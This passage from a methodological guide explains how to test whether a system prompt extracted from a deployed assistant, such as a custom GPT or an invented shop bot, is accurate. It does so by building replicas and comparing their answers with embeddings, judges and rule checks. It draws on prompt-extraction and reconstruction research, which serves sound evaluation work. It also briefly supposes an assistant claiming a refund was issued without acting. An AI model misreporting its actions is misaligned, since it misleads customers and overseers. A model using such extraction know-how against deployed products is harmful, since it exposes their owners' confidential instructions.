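Some recent models have fewer settings for the tester to choose. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature and two related settings, but developers can still choose among five levels of reasoning effort, which controls how deeply the model thinks before it answers. OpenAI has a similar setting, and the available levels depend on the model. Users of a finished assistant usually can't see which level the developer chose. A mismatch will tend to lower the score, for instance if a replica on low effort fails to apply the rule about fewer than five items in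 stock.

### Tools, files and memory

When building their replicas, Wei, Xue and colleagues assumed that two GPTs with the same instructions and the same *API schema* should give nearly identical answers. The schema is a machine-readable description of an outside service, including the data each request needs, and the model reads it when deciding whether to use the service. A replica therefore needs the original's schema as well as its instructions. The researchers could read the schemas in the traffic between their browser and OpenAI's servers. With other products, a tester may have to infer the tools from the answers.

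Even with an exact schema, the replica can't access the service behind it. The hardware shop won't let a stranger's assistant query its stock database, so the tester has to write a stand-in that returns invented figures. The replica will then report different quantities from the target, which lowers the score even if the extracted prompt is accurate. Copying figures from the target's answers into the stand-in would restore the score, but those answers would then match regardless of what the extracted prompt contained.

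Attached files cause the same dilemma. A GPT can have up to 20, which users may not be able to see. OpenAI advises builders to put rules in the instructions and reference material in the files, but builders can ignore this. If a complete extraction of the instructions lacks a rule, the rule may therefore be in a file. Without the files, the replica will do worse on any question that depends on them.

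Memory is easier to control. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, GPTs don't use saved memories, a user's custom instructions or earlier conversations. However, calling up a GPT in the middle of an ordinary chat gives it that chat's context, so a tester should open the GPT directly. If an assistant does have memory, testing the target and replica from one account could carry details from one to the other and make them more alike. Starting a new conversation for every question avoids this. If a test needs several turns, the tester can send both assistants the same messages, but each will also see its own earlier replies, so small differences can grow.

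### Text and filters that the platform adds

OpenAI puts a fixed opening before every builder's instructions, telling the model that it is a customised version of ChatGPT. Wei, Xue and colleagues used this opening to recognise a successful extraction. A tester who builds the replica as another GPT should cut the opening from the extracted text, because the platform will add it again, but one who uses the API should keep it, because the API won't add it. Other platforms may add text that nobody has extracted, and leaving it out of a replica would probably lower the score.

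Filters are harder to detect because the tester sees only the final answer. A refusal may come from the instructions, the model's training or a separate filter. If both assistants run on one platform, its filter may give them identical refusals, which count as perfect matches even though the instructions didn't cause them. If only the target has a filter, the questions it blocks lower the score. It therefore makes sense to count refusals separately from other answers. Kirgis and colleagues mention a related problem in ChatGPT, which moves some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. Researchers can't test this at scale through the API.

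### Replicas outside the original product

Many replicas run through an API because it is cheaper, easier to automate, or the only option. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this affects benchmark scores. It put the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, once through the chat website and once through the closest matching API model. The benchmarks covered general ability, knowledge, social bias and the tendency to side with the user.

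Their controls are a good model for anyone building a replica. They used new accounts with memory off and a fresh browser profile for each of five trials. They disabled tools, or in Gemini's case asked the model not to search the web. They submitted each question to website and API within seconds, then reduced both answers to plain text and graded them in the same way. Their software also avoided pasting, because one website turned long pasted questions into file attachments. (The paper is inconsistent about conversation history. The main text describes a new chat for every question, but an appendix has 200 questions on bias running in sequence. A rerun with fresh conversations gave two of the systems almost the same accuracy, so this hardly matters.)

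Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The researchers then tried to close the gap by adding publicly circulated copies of the chat products' system prompts to the API requests. Copies existed for five of the systems, which gave 45 pairs of system and benchmark. The mean absolute gap in accuracy fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, and 22 of the 45 gaps were still statistically significant.

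Those two averages don't match the 45 gaps the paper lists, which average 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them. Wang and colleagues may have averaged over individual questions, where errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Either way, the prompts brought no overall improvement.

The averages also don't show large changes on individual tests. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the likeliest continuation of a short scene, GPT 5.3's gap grew from 3.1 to 28.3 points because its accuracy through the API fell from 88% to 63%. For the faster version of Gemini 3 Flash, the gap on a pronoun test shrank from 5.0 points to 0.2. On a test of judging personal disputes without siding with the narrator, the same system scored 19 points higher through the API than on the website before the prompt was added, and 11 points lower afterwards. The prompts clearly affected behaviour but didn't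 reliably make it more like the product's.

There are two possible explanations. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, or the websites may differ from the API in other ways, perhaps even in the exact version of the model. Settings are a less likely cause. On two benchmarks, changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the reasoning effort had a significant effect in only one of eight comparisons. Both benchmarks were multiple-choice, so the wording of longer answers could still be more sensitive to these settings. If someone's API replica scores badly, either explanation could apply, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

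A low score from such a replica is therefore weak evidence against the text. The tester also can't apply a standard correction, because the direction of the gap varies. In Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which gave psychological questionnaires to seven models by both routes, found lower hostility through the API.

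Building the replica inside the original product is cleaner, but this option is ending for custom GPTs. OpenAI no longer lets personal accounts create GPTs, and it plans to retire those in standard Enterprise workspaces on December 11, 2026. People who own an older GPT may be able to replace its instructions and use it as a replica until it is retired.

API models are retired too, though not always at the same time as their counterparts in the product. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026 but stayed in the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Conversely, OpenAI announced a shutdown date of August 10, 2026 for the API model that Wang and colleagues had matched to GPT 5.3 Instant. Testers should save every answer so that others can check the result even if they can no longer repeat the test.

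### When public information makes the match

A tester can also make a replica resemble its target by copying what the target shows everybody. Suppose the hardware shop's website introduces its assistant as "Harrow Lane stock assistant: ask about products, prices and availability". A replica given only that line would answer most customers' questions in the right role and on the right subjects. So if the tester adds the line to a worthless extracted text, the replica will still look good.

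The test by Wei, Xue and colleagues can't show how much of the match between replica and target came from public information. They gave their replicas the targets' names and descriptions, and asked the sample questions from the targets' welcome pages. They then compared the match with how well the target's answers matched each other, which doesn't isolate the effect of that information.

Leaving public information out is not always right, because the target's model may receive it too. The fair solution is to include it in two replicas, one with the extracted text and one without. What the text contributes is then

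gain = sim(target, public information + text) − sim(target, public information alone)

If the two similarities were 0.80 and 0.78, the text would have added only 0.02, even though 0.80 looks high by itself. The same subtraction works for attached files the tester has copied.

A replica can also pick up information that wasn't in the extracted prompt. OpenAI's GPT editor has a conversational mode in which ChatGPT helps draft the GPT from the user's description, so a tester who uses it may end up testing instructions that ChatGPT wrote. A replica with web search can look up the target's public page, or even a leaked copy of its prompt. Testers also contaminate the text if they fill a gap with a rule they have noticed in the target's answers. They should paste in the extracted text unchanged, removing only platform text that the new platform will add again.

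### A record of one replica

Readers can judge a comparison only if the tester records these conditions. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a reporting checklist that covers the means of access, the exact API name and version, and whether questions shared a conversation or were sent separately. A tester using a replica needs to record the same details for both assistants. The record below is for an invented test of the hardware shop's assistant.

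| Item | Target | Replica | Status | Likely effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Chat box on the shop's website | OpenAI's API | Unmatched | Usually lowers it |
| Model | GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the shop | gpt-6.2-astra | Name matched, exact version unknown | Lowers it if versions differ |
| Date | December 3, 2026 | Same day, each question within a minute of the target's | Matched | None |
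| Sampling | Not visible | Default settings | Unknown | Either way |
| Reasoning effort | Not visible | Low, guessed from the target's quick replies | Unknown | Lowers it if wrong |
| Stock tool | Live database | Stand-in with invented stock | Unmatched | Lowers it on quantities |
| Attached files | None visible | None | Unknown | Lowers it if the target has any |
| Memory and history | New private browser window for each question | Separate request for each question | Matched as far as visible | Probably none |
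| Platform's hidden text | Not visible | Whatever the API adds | Unknown | Probably lowers it |
| Output filter | One answer vanished while loading | None visible | Probably unmatched | Lowers it on sensitive questions |
| Public description | On the website | Included, with a second replica that has only this | Matched if the target's model receives it | Raises it for any text |

If the target reports eight drills in stock and the replica reports three, the difference doesn't show whether the extracted text is accurate, because the tester made up the replica's stock figure. But if the target regularly offers a reservation when stock is that low and the replica regularly doesn't, the extracted text is probably missing the rule about reservations.

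## Choosing the questions put to both assistants

The hardware shop's rule about reservations affects only answers about nearly sold-out items, so questions about well-stocked screws can't test it. A *diagnostic question* is one whose answer changes noticeably when the instructions change. Most questions aren't diagnostic, so a careless selection can produce a high similarity score for almost any recovered text.

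### Why most questions reveal little

Many questions have one accepted answer, and the model gives it whatever its instructions are. Chen and colleagues measured how much the instructions matter for different kinds of question. They took eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and wrote three system prompts for each: an original, a paraphrase of it, and an unrelated prompt for a different task in the same field. Four models answered 250 questions per benchmark under each prompt, three times over. The researchers compared the answers by embedding similarity and calculated

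η² = variation between prompts / total variation

This figure is 0 if the choice of prompt makes no difference and 1 if it accounts for everything. It was 0.429 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 0.017 on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The mean across benchmarks was 0.244, excluding one that had loaded the wrong data.

Chen and colleagues explain MMLU's low figure by its many canonical answers. GSM8K problems also have only one right answer each, but they point out that the step-by-step working varies, because different prompts lead the model to set it out differently. A tester who compared only the final answers would probably find GSM8K as uninformative as MMLU.

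Scoring answers for correctness hides the effect of the instructions in the same way. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested models from four families on 2,410 factual questions and found that adding a persona to the system prompt did not improve their performance. The models are old, but a tester should still expect the target and a replica with the wrong role to get similar scores.

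This limit also affects attempts to reconstruct instructions from answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) present one such method in *PRSA* and warn that it may fail on simple question-answering, where the output mostly reflects what the user typed. An answer that reflects too little of the instructions for anyone to infer them also reflects too little to test a guess about them.

### Ranking questions by how much the prompt matters

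Chen and colleagues' rule for finding diagnostic questions needs no judgement about what each question means. It has five steps:

1. Collect a pool of candidate questions.
2. Put each one to the model several times (they used three) under the original prompt, and equally often under an unrelated prompt from the same field.
3. Average the embeddings of the answers under each prompt, which gives two vectors per question.
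4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
5. Keep the questions with the lowest similarity. In their tests, 25 were enough.

A low similarity means the two prompts led to very different answers. The ranking doesn't involve the suspected copy, so the owner of a prompt can draw up the list of questions once and use it to test every suspected copy.

To test the rule, they used AUC to measure how well the questions distinguished a copy from an unrelated prompt. AUC is the probability that a copy scores higher than an unrelated prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They worked out the selection on 125 MMLU questions and applied it to another 125, where the AUC rose from 0.878 to 0.980. It rose in all nine settings they tried. Prompts matter least on MMLU, so the large gain there suggests that even a poor pool contains some good questions.

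Their other evidence is weaker than it looks. Where the original and unrelated answers had a similarity below 0.7, the copy's similarity to the original exceeded the unrelated prompt's by 0.199 on average. Where that similarity was above 0.85, the copy's lead was only 0.011. But the lead is calculated by subtracting the unrelated prompt's similarity from the copy's, so it will tend to be large wherever the unrelated prompt's similarity is small. The procedure also reuses the unrelated answers from the ranking as the baseline for the later comparison. With only three answers per question, some questions will be selected because their unrelated answers happened to differ from the original's. Their baselines will tend to be too low, which overstates the lead of any suspected copy. Collecting fresh unrelated answers for the selected questions would avoid this.

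The rule also requires answers generated with the original prompt. An owner can generate as many as they like, but an outsider has to get them from the target. Asking 250 questions three times each takes 750 messages, which many websites won't allow. The ranking would also reflect every other difference between the target and the tester's own set-up. An outsider can rank the questions without contacting the target by using the recovered text in place of the original, but that selects only questions whose answers depend on what the recovered text already contains.

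A more basic problem is that the rule favours broad differences over instructions that seldom apply. For a benchmark of medical exam questions, Chen and colleagues' original prompt asks for key findings, possible diagnoses, reasoning and an answer. The unrelated prompt asks for teaching modules with learning objectives and a marking scheme. For nearly any question that a model can answer under both prompts, layout alone will distinguish the two answers. If the hardware shop used the rule with an unrelated prompt for writing product descriptions, the top 25 questions would be those where a short stock report differs most from a paragraph of advertising. A question about an item with three left would rank almost the same as one about an item with three hundred left, because the offer of a reservation is one sentence in an answer that differs anyway.

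### Four sources of questions

| Source | Example for the hardware shop | What it covers | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starter questions on the welcome page | "What drills do you have?" | The main function | Exceptions, limits and refusals |
| General user questions | "Who are you and what do you do?" | Role and self-description | Rules that need a particular product or figure |
| Benchmark items | A school physics question | Style, or the rule on staying on topic | Nearly everything specific to the shop |
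| Questions written from the recovered text | "Do you have this drill?", about one that is nearly sold out | Each clause in the text | Clauses that the text lacks |

Wei and Xue used starter questions for their replicas. These questions are realistic and easy to find, but the developer picks them to show what the assistant is for, and the public description usually covers that already.

Li and colleagues used ten general questions that suit any assistant, such as how it would approach a task or respond to an unsafe request. They deliberately left out anything specific to one field so that they could compare very different assistants fairly. The drawback is that no question mentions a product, so none can trigger their stock-keeping bot's rule for stock below ten units, and at best the bot might describe the rule.

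Describing a rule is also different from following it. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) sets out to test whether models that can repeat their constraints on request still break them. If they do, two assistants could describe the same rules but act differently.

The results suggest that the ten questions don't separate good texts from bad ones very well. For chatbots, Li and colleagues' extraction method improved on earlier methods by an average of 12.5% in similarity to the original prompt, but by only 2.3% in similarity of answers. The better texts may have produced almost the same behaviour as the worse ones, but questions that leave most of a prompt unused are weak evidence for that. For agents, which they tested on 100 web tasks instead, the improvement in behaviour was 34.3%, though part of that may come from also scoring the agents' actions.

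Benchmark questions are plentiful and free, and they suit a general assistant but not a narrow one. The hardware shop's assistant would decline almost every MMLU question as off topic. If a replica declined them too, 250 matching refusals would test only the clause that limits the assistant's topics.

An accident in Chen and colleagues' study shows how much a mismatch can matter. They had written prompts for analysing contracts, but their software silently loaded ordinary reading-comprehension passages. The models mostly extracted answers from the passages whatever the prompt was. Of the 11 comparisons in the whole study that did no better than guessing, five came from this benchmark. (Even so, Claude's answers still separated the prompts almost perfectly when Claude was used on both sides.)

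Questions written for one assistant can do better than benchmark questions, even with far fewer of them. Chen and colleagues handwrote five questions for each of four professional fields, including contract analysis and clinical diagnosis, to test the boundaries of what the prompt covers. The copy's average lead over the unrelated prompt was 0.194, about the same as on the most sensitive of the benchmark questions. The comparison is rough because the fields and models differ, but twenty handwritten questions take little effort to try.

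### How many random questions a rare rule needs

Suppose that 1 customer question in 200 triggers some rule, and that a tester draws questions at random from what customers ask. The probability that at least one of *n* questions triggers the rule is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

For 20 questions this is 1 − 0.905, or about 9.5%. For 100 it is 39%. To reach 95%, the tester needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 598

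or about 600 questions. Real prompts have many such rules. If a prompt has 30, each with its own 1-in-200 trigger, 20 random questions will touch about three of them on average. Touching all 30 with 95% probability takes nearly 1,300 questions, assuming that the triggers are independent.

A rule missing from the replica can go unnoticed even when one of the questions triggers it. If the replica's similarity to the target drops from 0.8 to 0.3 on that question alone, the average over 600 questions falls by less than 0.001. Adding more random questions makes it more likely that at least one will trigger the rule, but it also reduces each question's effect on the average. Unless someone reads the answers that differ most, the test will pass a replica with a missing rule.

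Yang and colleagues found a real example in Math, a custom GPT with more than a million conversations. Entering 4 in its calculator mode starts a story told in pictures made of text characters. The GPT's official introduction doesn't mention this. Three other reconstruction methods failed to recover it, and a tester with a few hundred maths problems would very probably miss it too. Yet Yang and colleagues usually scored a reconstructed text on just two test inputs, with three answers to each. If a rule applies to 1 in 200 inputs, two random inputs would trigger it only about 1% of the time, so their scores are almost no use for checking whether a reconstruction includes such rules.

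### Testing clause by clause

It is much more efficient to write questions for each clause of the recovered text. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) automates this for developers testing their own prompts. A language model lists the prompt's rules for the output, writes the inverse of each rule, and then writes test inputs for both. In one example, the prompt is to identify the part of speech of a word in a sentence and return only the tag. A test based on an inverse rule used the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb, making the model more likely to return more than the tag.

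Across four models, the output broke the prompt's rules more often on tests written from rules than on tests from a model that had simply been asked for good ones, and most often on tests written from inverse rules. Tests from inverse rules helped most with the strongest model, which makes sense because a strong model gets the easy cases right even without careful instructions.

To compare a replica with a target, the tester also needs to build two replicas, one with the whole recovered text and one without the clause in question, and ask both the same question several times. If their answers don't differ, the question can't provide evidence about that clause. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) used a similar filter in *SEQUOR* when they collected instructions for a benchmark. They had models answer 100 tasks without a given instruction and kept the instruction only if each of three judging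 models found that at least 70% of the answers failed to satisfy it. An instruction to answer in proper English would fail this filter, because models do that anyway.

The results for the hardware shop might look like this:

| Clause | Question | With the clause | Without it | Diagnostic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a reservation below five | "Do you have this drill?" (three left) | States the stock, offers to reserve one | States the stock | Yes |
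| At most three sentences | "Which drill suits a beginner?" | Three sentences | A long comparison | Yes |
| Nothing but products, prices and availability | "Write me a birthday poem" | Declines | Writes one | Yes |
| Never reveal supplier prices | "What do you pay for this hammer?" | Declines | Replies that it has no such figure | Weakly |
| Give prices in pounds | "How much is this hammer?" | Pounds | Pounds, as in the stock data | No |
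| Advice on a smell of gas | "My heater smells of gas" | Leave and ring the emergency line | The same | No |

When a question fails, asking for the opposite of what the clause requires sometimes works. If the clause requires prices in pounds, for example, a customer could ask for the price in euros. A replica without the clause would probably convert it. The gas clause is harder to test, because the model's training produces the same advice even without the clause.

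The tester then puts the diagnostic questions to the target. To test the reservation rule, the tester first has to find an item that is running low at the real shop and enter the same quantity in the replica's stand-in database. The tester then compares only whether each assistant offers a reservation. If the target offers one, as the full replica does, that supports the clause. If the target behaves like the replica without the clause, the clause may be invented or out of date. The target's model may also simply not follow the clause reliably, so the tester has reason to ask more than once.

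This procedure is good at exposing invented clauses. If a recovered text invents a duty to arrange deliveries, one question about delivery will usually expose it. But the procedure can't find clauses that the recovered text omits, because nobody writes a question for a rule they have never seen. It therefore tests precision but hardly tests recall. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their tests, which are exhaustive only if the list of rules is. They add that prompts have no equivalent of code coverage, the measure of which parts of a program its tests have run.

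A tester can still search for missing clauses, though with less certainty. Lines that appear in only one of several extractions are obvious candidates, as are rules that similar assistants usually have. A shop's assistant may well have a rule about returns, discounts or competitors, so these subjects are worth asking about even if the recovered text doesn't mention them. The tester can also vary one detail at a time, for instance by asking about items with twenty, ten, five and two left in stock. If the target's answer changes at some point and the replica's doesn't, the recovered text is probably missing a rule. The test should also keep a set of ordinary customer questions, because they are the only part that doesn't depend on a guess about the prompt.

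### Questions that have already been used

Some reconstruction methods choose a text *because* it reproduces the target's answers. In Yang and colleagues' formula, the best text *p* is the one that maximises

M(F(p, x), y)

where *x* is a known input, *y* is the target's answer to it, F is the model and M measures similarity. If a tester then asks *x* again and finds that the replica's answer resembles *y*, the test has only confirmed that the optimisation worked.

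In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the hidden prompt asks for advertising copy about whatever product the user names, in a colloquial style with emoji. From a single example about a mobile phone, GPT-3.5 inferred an instruction to write an engaging advertisement for a mobile phone. This instruction does quite well on the input "mobile phone", but on "laptop" it could produce an advertisement for the wrong product. To avoid this, their method has a second stage that removes words too closely tied to the original input. In a test on six categories of prompt, leaving out this stage lowered the similarity in meaning between the two assistants' answers from 0.80 to 0.68.

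Test questions should therefore be new, and new wording alone may not be enough. Li and colleagues report that the extraction methods had not seen their ten general questions. But two of the methods they compared used answers that they had obtained by asking the assistant to introduce itself in detail, and one of the ten questions asks who the assistant is and what its role is. A prompt extracted from a self-introduction has an advantage on that question.

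Sharma and colleagues chose their test inputs better. They rebuilt a prompt from their extracted rules and compared its behaviour with the original's. The inputs came from a separate generator that had no access to the rules, which kept the test from favouring them. The reported score of 96.8% is less useful than the design, because it is the cosine between two sets of failure rates. A cosine stays high even if one prompt fails twice as often as the other, as long as the rates rise and fall together.

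The same caution applies to repairs. If the tester sees that the replica never offers a reservation and adds the missing rule, the questions that helped reveal the gap have shaped the reconstruction and can no longer test it independently. The simplest protection is to divide the questions into two sets before starting, use one for exploring and repairing, and keep the other unused until the text is final. Both sets should include questions on every clause, or the final test will leave out rules that the first set covered.

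### Single questions and longer conversations

Most of this research uses single questions in fresh conversations. These require few resources and can be repeated exactly, and a difference in one answer can't affect the next. Chen and colleagues tested only single questions, and Sharma and colleagues' tool doesn't support prompts for conversations with several turns. But some instructions only matter over several turns, such as asking for an order number before discussing a return, or not offering a reservation again to someone who has declined it.

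Assistants also follow their instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. Canaverde and colleagues gave 11 models an instruction in the first of 50 turns and checked every answer. With a single instruction, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. When the user added instructions in later turns, up to three in total, it fell by 63%. These instructions all came from the user, and models may follow a system prompt more consistently. *IHDec* (2026) studied system prompts and also found lower adherence over several turns than in a single turn. The drop was largest when the user contradicted the system prompt twice.

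*ContextEcho* (2026) examined 57 long coding sessions and found that models drifted from their usual persona early on. A model that denied having preferences in a fresh chat would later say that it preferred Python. So a replica could match the target perfectly in fresh chats and still differ from it after an hour's work.

A tester cannot estimate how an assistant will behave later in a conversation from how it behaves earlier. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compared models that received a question all at once with the same models receiving it in pieces over several turns. Llama-3.3-70B led another model by 5.1 points when the question came all at once, but had practically no lead when it came in pieces.

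Longer conversations can also make a poor replica look more accurate than it is. If both assistants gradually stop following their instructions and revert to the default behaviour of the model they share, their answers will grow more alike. It therefore makes sense to ask the same diagnostic question at the start and again after a fixed series of messages. If the target still follows the rule being tested the second time and the replica doesn't, the recovered text may lack something that reinforces the rule, such as a reminder or a worked example.

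Diagnostic questions can disturb the conversation. ContextEcho avoids this by saving the state of a session and putting its questions to a copy. On an ordinary website, the tester has to repeat the whole series of messages for each question. Five questions, each at the end of a ten-message conversation, take 55 messages per assistant, compared with five if the tester asks them without the preceding conversation. Few testers can run many such conversations, so the best rules to test this way are those that single questions have already shown to be diagnostic and those that can't take effect in a single turn.

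## Scoring how alike the answers are

Once both assistants have answered the same questions, the tester has to decide how alike the answers are. The tester can use word overlap and embedding similarity, as when comparing prompts. With answers, the tester can also ask a person or a language model to judge what an answer would mean for the customer, use software to check whether it follows a rule, and compare what the two assistants did.

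### One refund, seven kinds of score

Suppose the hardware shop has a second assistant for returns, and its hidden instructions allow refunds only within 30 days. A customer wants to return an unopened drill after 35 days. The target answers: "You bought the drill 35 days ago, so we cannot refund it." Two replicas, each with a different recovered text, answer the same question:

- Replica A: "You bought the drill 35 days ago, so we can refund it."
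- Replica B: "Sorry, refunds are only possible within 30 days of purchase."

Replica B makes the target's decision and replica A makes the opposite one.

| Score | Replica A (grants it) | Replica B (refuses it) | Detects the wrong decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, Jaccard | 0.85 | 0.05 | No, it prefers A |
| Word overlap, ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.09 | No, it prefers A |
| Embedding similarity | Very high | Usually lower | Usually not |
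| Language model as judge | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Yes, if asked about the decision |
| Human rating | Different decision | Same decision | Yes |
| Task accuracy | Unknown | Unknown | Only for someone who knows the policy |
| Format check (one sentence, no list) | Same | Same | No |
| Rule check (does it refuse?) | Different | Same | Yes |
| Action (did it issue a refund?) | Different | Same | Yes, if the action is visible |

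Task accuracy doesn't help an outsider here, because the right answer depends on the policy they are trying to recover.

### Words and vectors

Word overlap is good at finding stock phrases, fixed disclaimers and headings, which instructions often prescribe, but it also picks up the underlying model's habits of phrasing. In their August 2026 study of copied prompts, Chen and colleagues compared embeddings with TF-IDF, a form of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. When the original prompt and the copy both ran on Claude, the two methods performed similarly. TF-IDF had a higher AUC than embeddings on MMLU (0.927 against 0.891) but a lower one on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another (0.930 against 0.987). When the original ran on Claude and the copy on GPT, TF-IDF scored lower than embeddings on both MMLU (0.794 against 0.833) and MNLI (0.772 against 0.893).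 Embeddings are therefore the safer choice for a tester who isn't sure which model the target uses.

In that study, the choice of embedding model changed mean AUC by less than 0.02 across three models, but most scores were so close to 1 that they had little room to differ. On MMLU, where scores were lower, the three models scored 0.891, 0.918 and 0.945. The study lists the two larger models only for comparisons with Claude on both sides. Yang and colleagues also swapped embedding models, and the ranking of recovery methods stayed broadly the same.

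Telling a rule from its opposite is much harder than telling a copied prompt from an unrelated one, which is the task these results cover. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a safety check that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and flags the rewrite if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One rewrite changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into one to administer it, and still scored 0.96. The check did worst on rewrites that weakened "must" to "should" or altered a quantity, and the rules in system prompts depend heavily on such wording and quantities.

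Other embedding models did better. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original, the two strongest models scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time, though these figures are rough because the test sets had only ten pairs of each kind. Outside such a test, a reversal tends to keep nearly all the words and a paraphrase tends to replace them, as replicas A and B do. In Frias's material, the average word overlap with the original was about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full paraphrases, and even the better models then scored the reversals higher.

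The problem is worse in longer texts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two versions of a 44-word sentence about research grants, one with "may" and the other with "may very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one raised it to 0.98. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) also found that changes of meaning were harder to detect in longer sentences. A real reply about a refund might contain a greeting, an apology and two paragraphs on how to pack the drill, with the decision in a single sentence, so it would help to compare only that sentence.

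Embedding similarity can also drop when the decision is the same. Chen and colleagues added one sentence to the start of a copied prompt, asking for a formal academic tone. The AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.547, close to guessing, on MNLI, where answers are short, but hardly changed on MMLU. When an answer is a label and a line of explanation, much of what can be compared is its tone.

### Several answers per question

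Because the target's answers vary, a single pair of answers may differ by chance. Suppose the target offers a reservation in 70% of its answers to a question and the replica does so in 30%. With three answers from each, about 26% of the time the replica will offer a reservation at least as often as the target, and the tester will miss the difference. With ten answers from each, this happens about 5% of the time.

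Averaging the embedding vectors of several answers reduces random variation, and Chen and colleagues average three per question. Each vector has a part that the answers share and a part that varies randomly. The random parts point in different directions and partly cancel, so averaging N answers divides the variance by N. With three answers, the typical size of the random part falls to 1/√3, or about 58%, of its original value.

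Averaging also raises the similarity itself. Let *r* be the mean similarity between two single answers from the target, and *s* the mean similarity between a single answer from the target and one from the replica. If all vectors have length 1 and the replica's answers vary as much as the target's, the similarity between two averages is roughly

s / (r + (1 − r)/N)

To compare the target with itself, replace *s* with *r*. With *r* = 0.80 and *s* = 0.72, the results are:

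| Answers averaged | Target with itself | Replica with target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

The replica is the same in every row, yet its score rises from 0.72 to 0.88. A score from averaged vectors therefore can't be compared with one from single answers, and any reported similarity should be accompanied by the number of answers used to compute it.

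An average can also hide differences between the target's answers. If the target refuses half of all similar refund requests and grants the other half, its average vector lies between the two decisions, and a replica that always answers "it depends" might come close to it. Counting refusals and approvals avoids this problem and needs no further questions, because the tester already has the answers.

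### Models and people as judges

A language model can classify two answers as equivalent or not. Chen and colleagues recommend trying this, but decided against it themselves because it is expensive at scale and because the results depend on the model's own prompt and can change from one run to the next.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from computer code, where running two programs shows whether they do the same thing. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared several measures with the results of running the code. At a setting that wrongly accepted 1% of non-equivalent pairs, the best judge found 68% of the equivalent ones, while measures of textual similarity found 26% to 29%. With a different prompt, the same judge found only 37%. Changing the judge can matter less than changing its prompt. *Functional Entropy* (2026) used a judge to predict whether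 code was correct, and switching to a weaker model lowered the AUC by 0.023 on one set of Python answers and did not lower it on another.

The judge's prompt should therefore ask about the decision. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) gives a useful example. Its judge compared theories of how people choose, scoring 1 for the same decision rule, 0.5 for a recognisable variant and 0 for an unrelated mechanism. The judge was instructed to ignore both wording and parameter values. Anyone testing a replica should leave out the instruction about parameter values, or the judge will treat a 30-day limit and a 60-day limit as the same rule.

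Averaging a judge's ratings can hide a bad match. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate pairs of answers from 1 to 10 on accuracy, completeness, semantics, sentiment and tone. For prompts written for GPT-3.5, one of the weaker recovery methods scored 3.6 on accuracy and 3.3 on completeness but 7.6 on both sentiment and tone. Its average of 5.3 across all five looks like a moderate success. No method scored below 6.9 on sentiment or tone, so those two ratings do little to distinguish good recoveries from bad ones.

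Human raters can recognise a refusal in any wording, but they are slow and expensive. Yang and colleagues recruited 20 raters, half of them with doctorates in information security, for 50 prompts. The raters didn't know which method had produced an answer, and the order was random. They scored each pair from 1 to 10 and described the differences. The descriptions were probably more useful than the scores, because they often pointed to leftovers from the example that a prompt had been inferred from. A similarity score would have fallen in those cases without showing why.

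### Accuracy, rules and actions

Task accuracy is the share of questions an assistant gets right. It is easy to compute for benchmark questions, but equal accuracy doesn't mean equal answers. If the target and the replica each get 80% right, they could fail on the same questions or on entirely different ones, in which case only one of them is right on 40% of the questions. The tester should at least compare the results question by question, and compare the wrong answers too, since two assistants can get the same question wrong in different ways.

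Format and rule checks are narrower but much more reliable. A few lines of code can count sentences, look for a pound sign or test whether a table has the right columns. For a decision such as whether to give a refund, a person or a judge model can record yes or no. Each check covers one clause of the prompt and gives a result that anyone can verify. The checks cover only what the tester thought of, so it makes sense to run an embedding comparison as well and read the pairs with the lowest scores.

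For an assistant that uses tools, what it does matters more than what it writes. A returns assistant might tell a customer that the refund is on its way without calling the payment service. Comparing actions means checking which tools each assistant called, with what values and in what order. A strict comparison can count harmless differences as errors, because the order may not matter. For example, an assistant could look up a drill's price and stock in either order before answering.

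### When the text matches and the actions don't

Li and colleagues (November 2026) measured both. They ran GPT-4o with each of 150 system prompts, which spanned five levels of complexity. The simplest prompts were bare personas. The next three levels added output formats or tools, then decision logic, then protective instructions, and the last level used real commercial prompts. Better prompts hardly raised the embedding similarity of the answers to the ten general questions.

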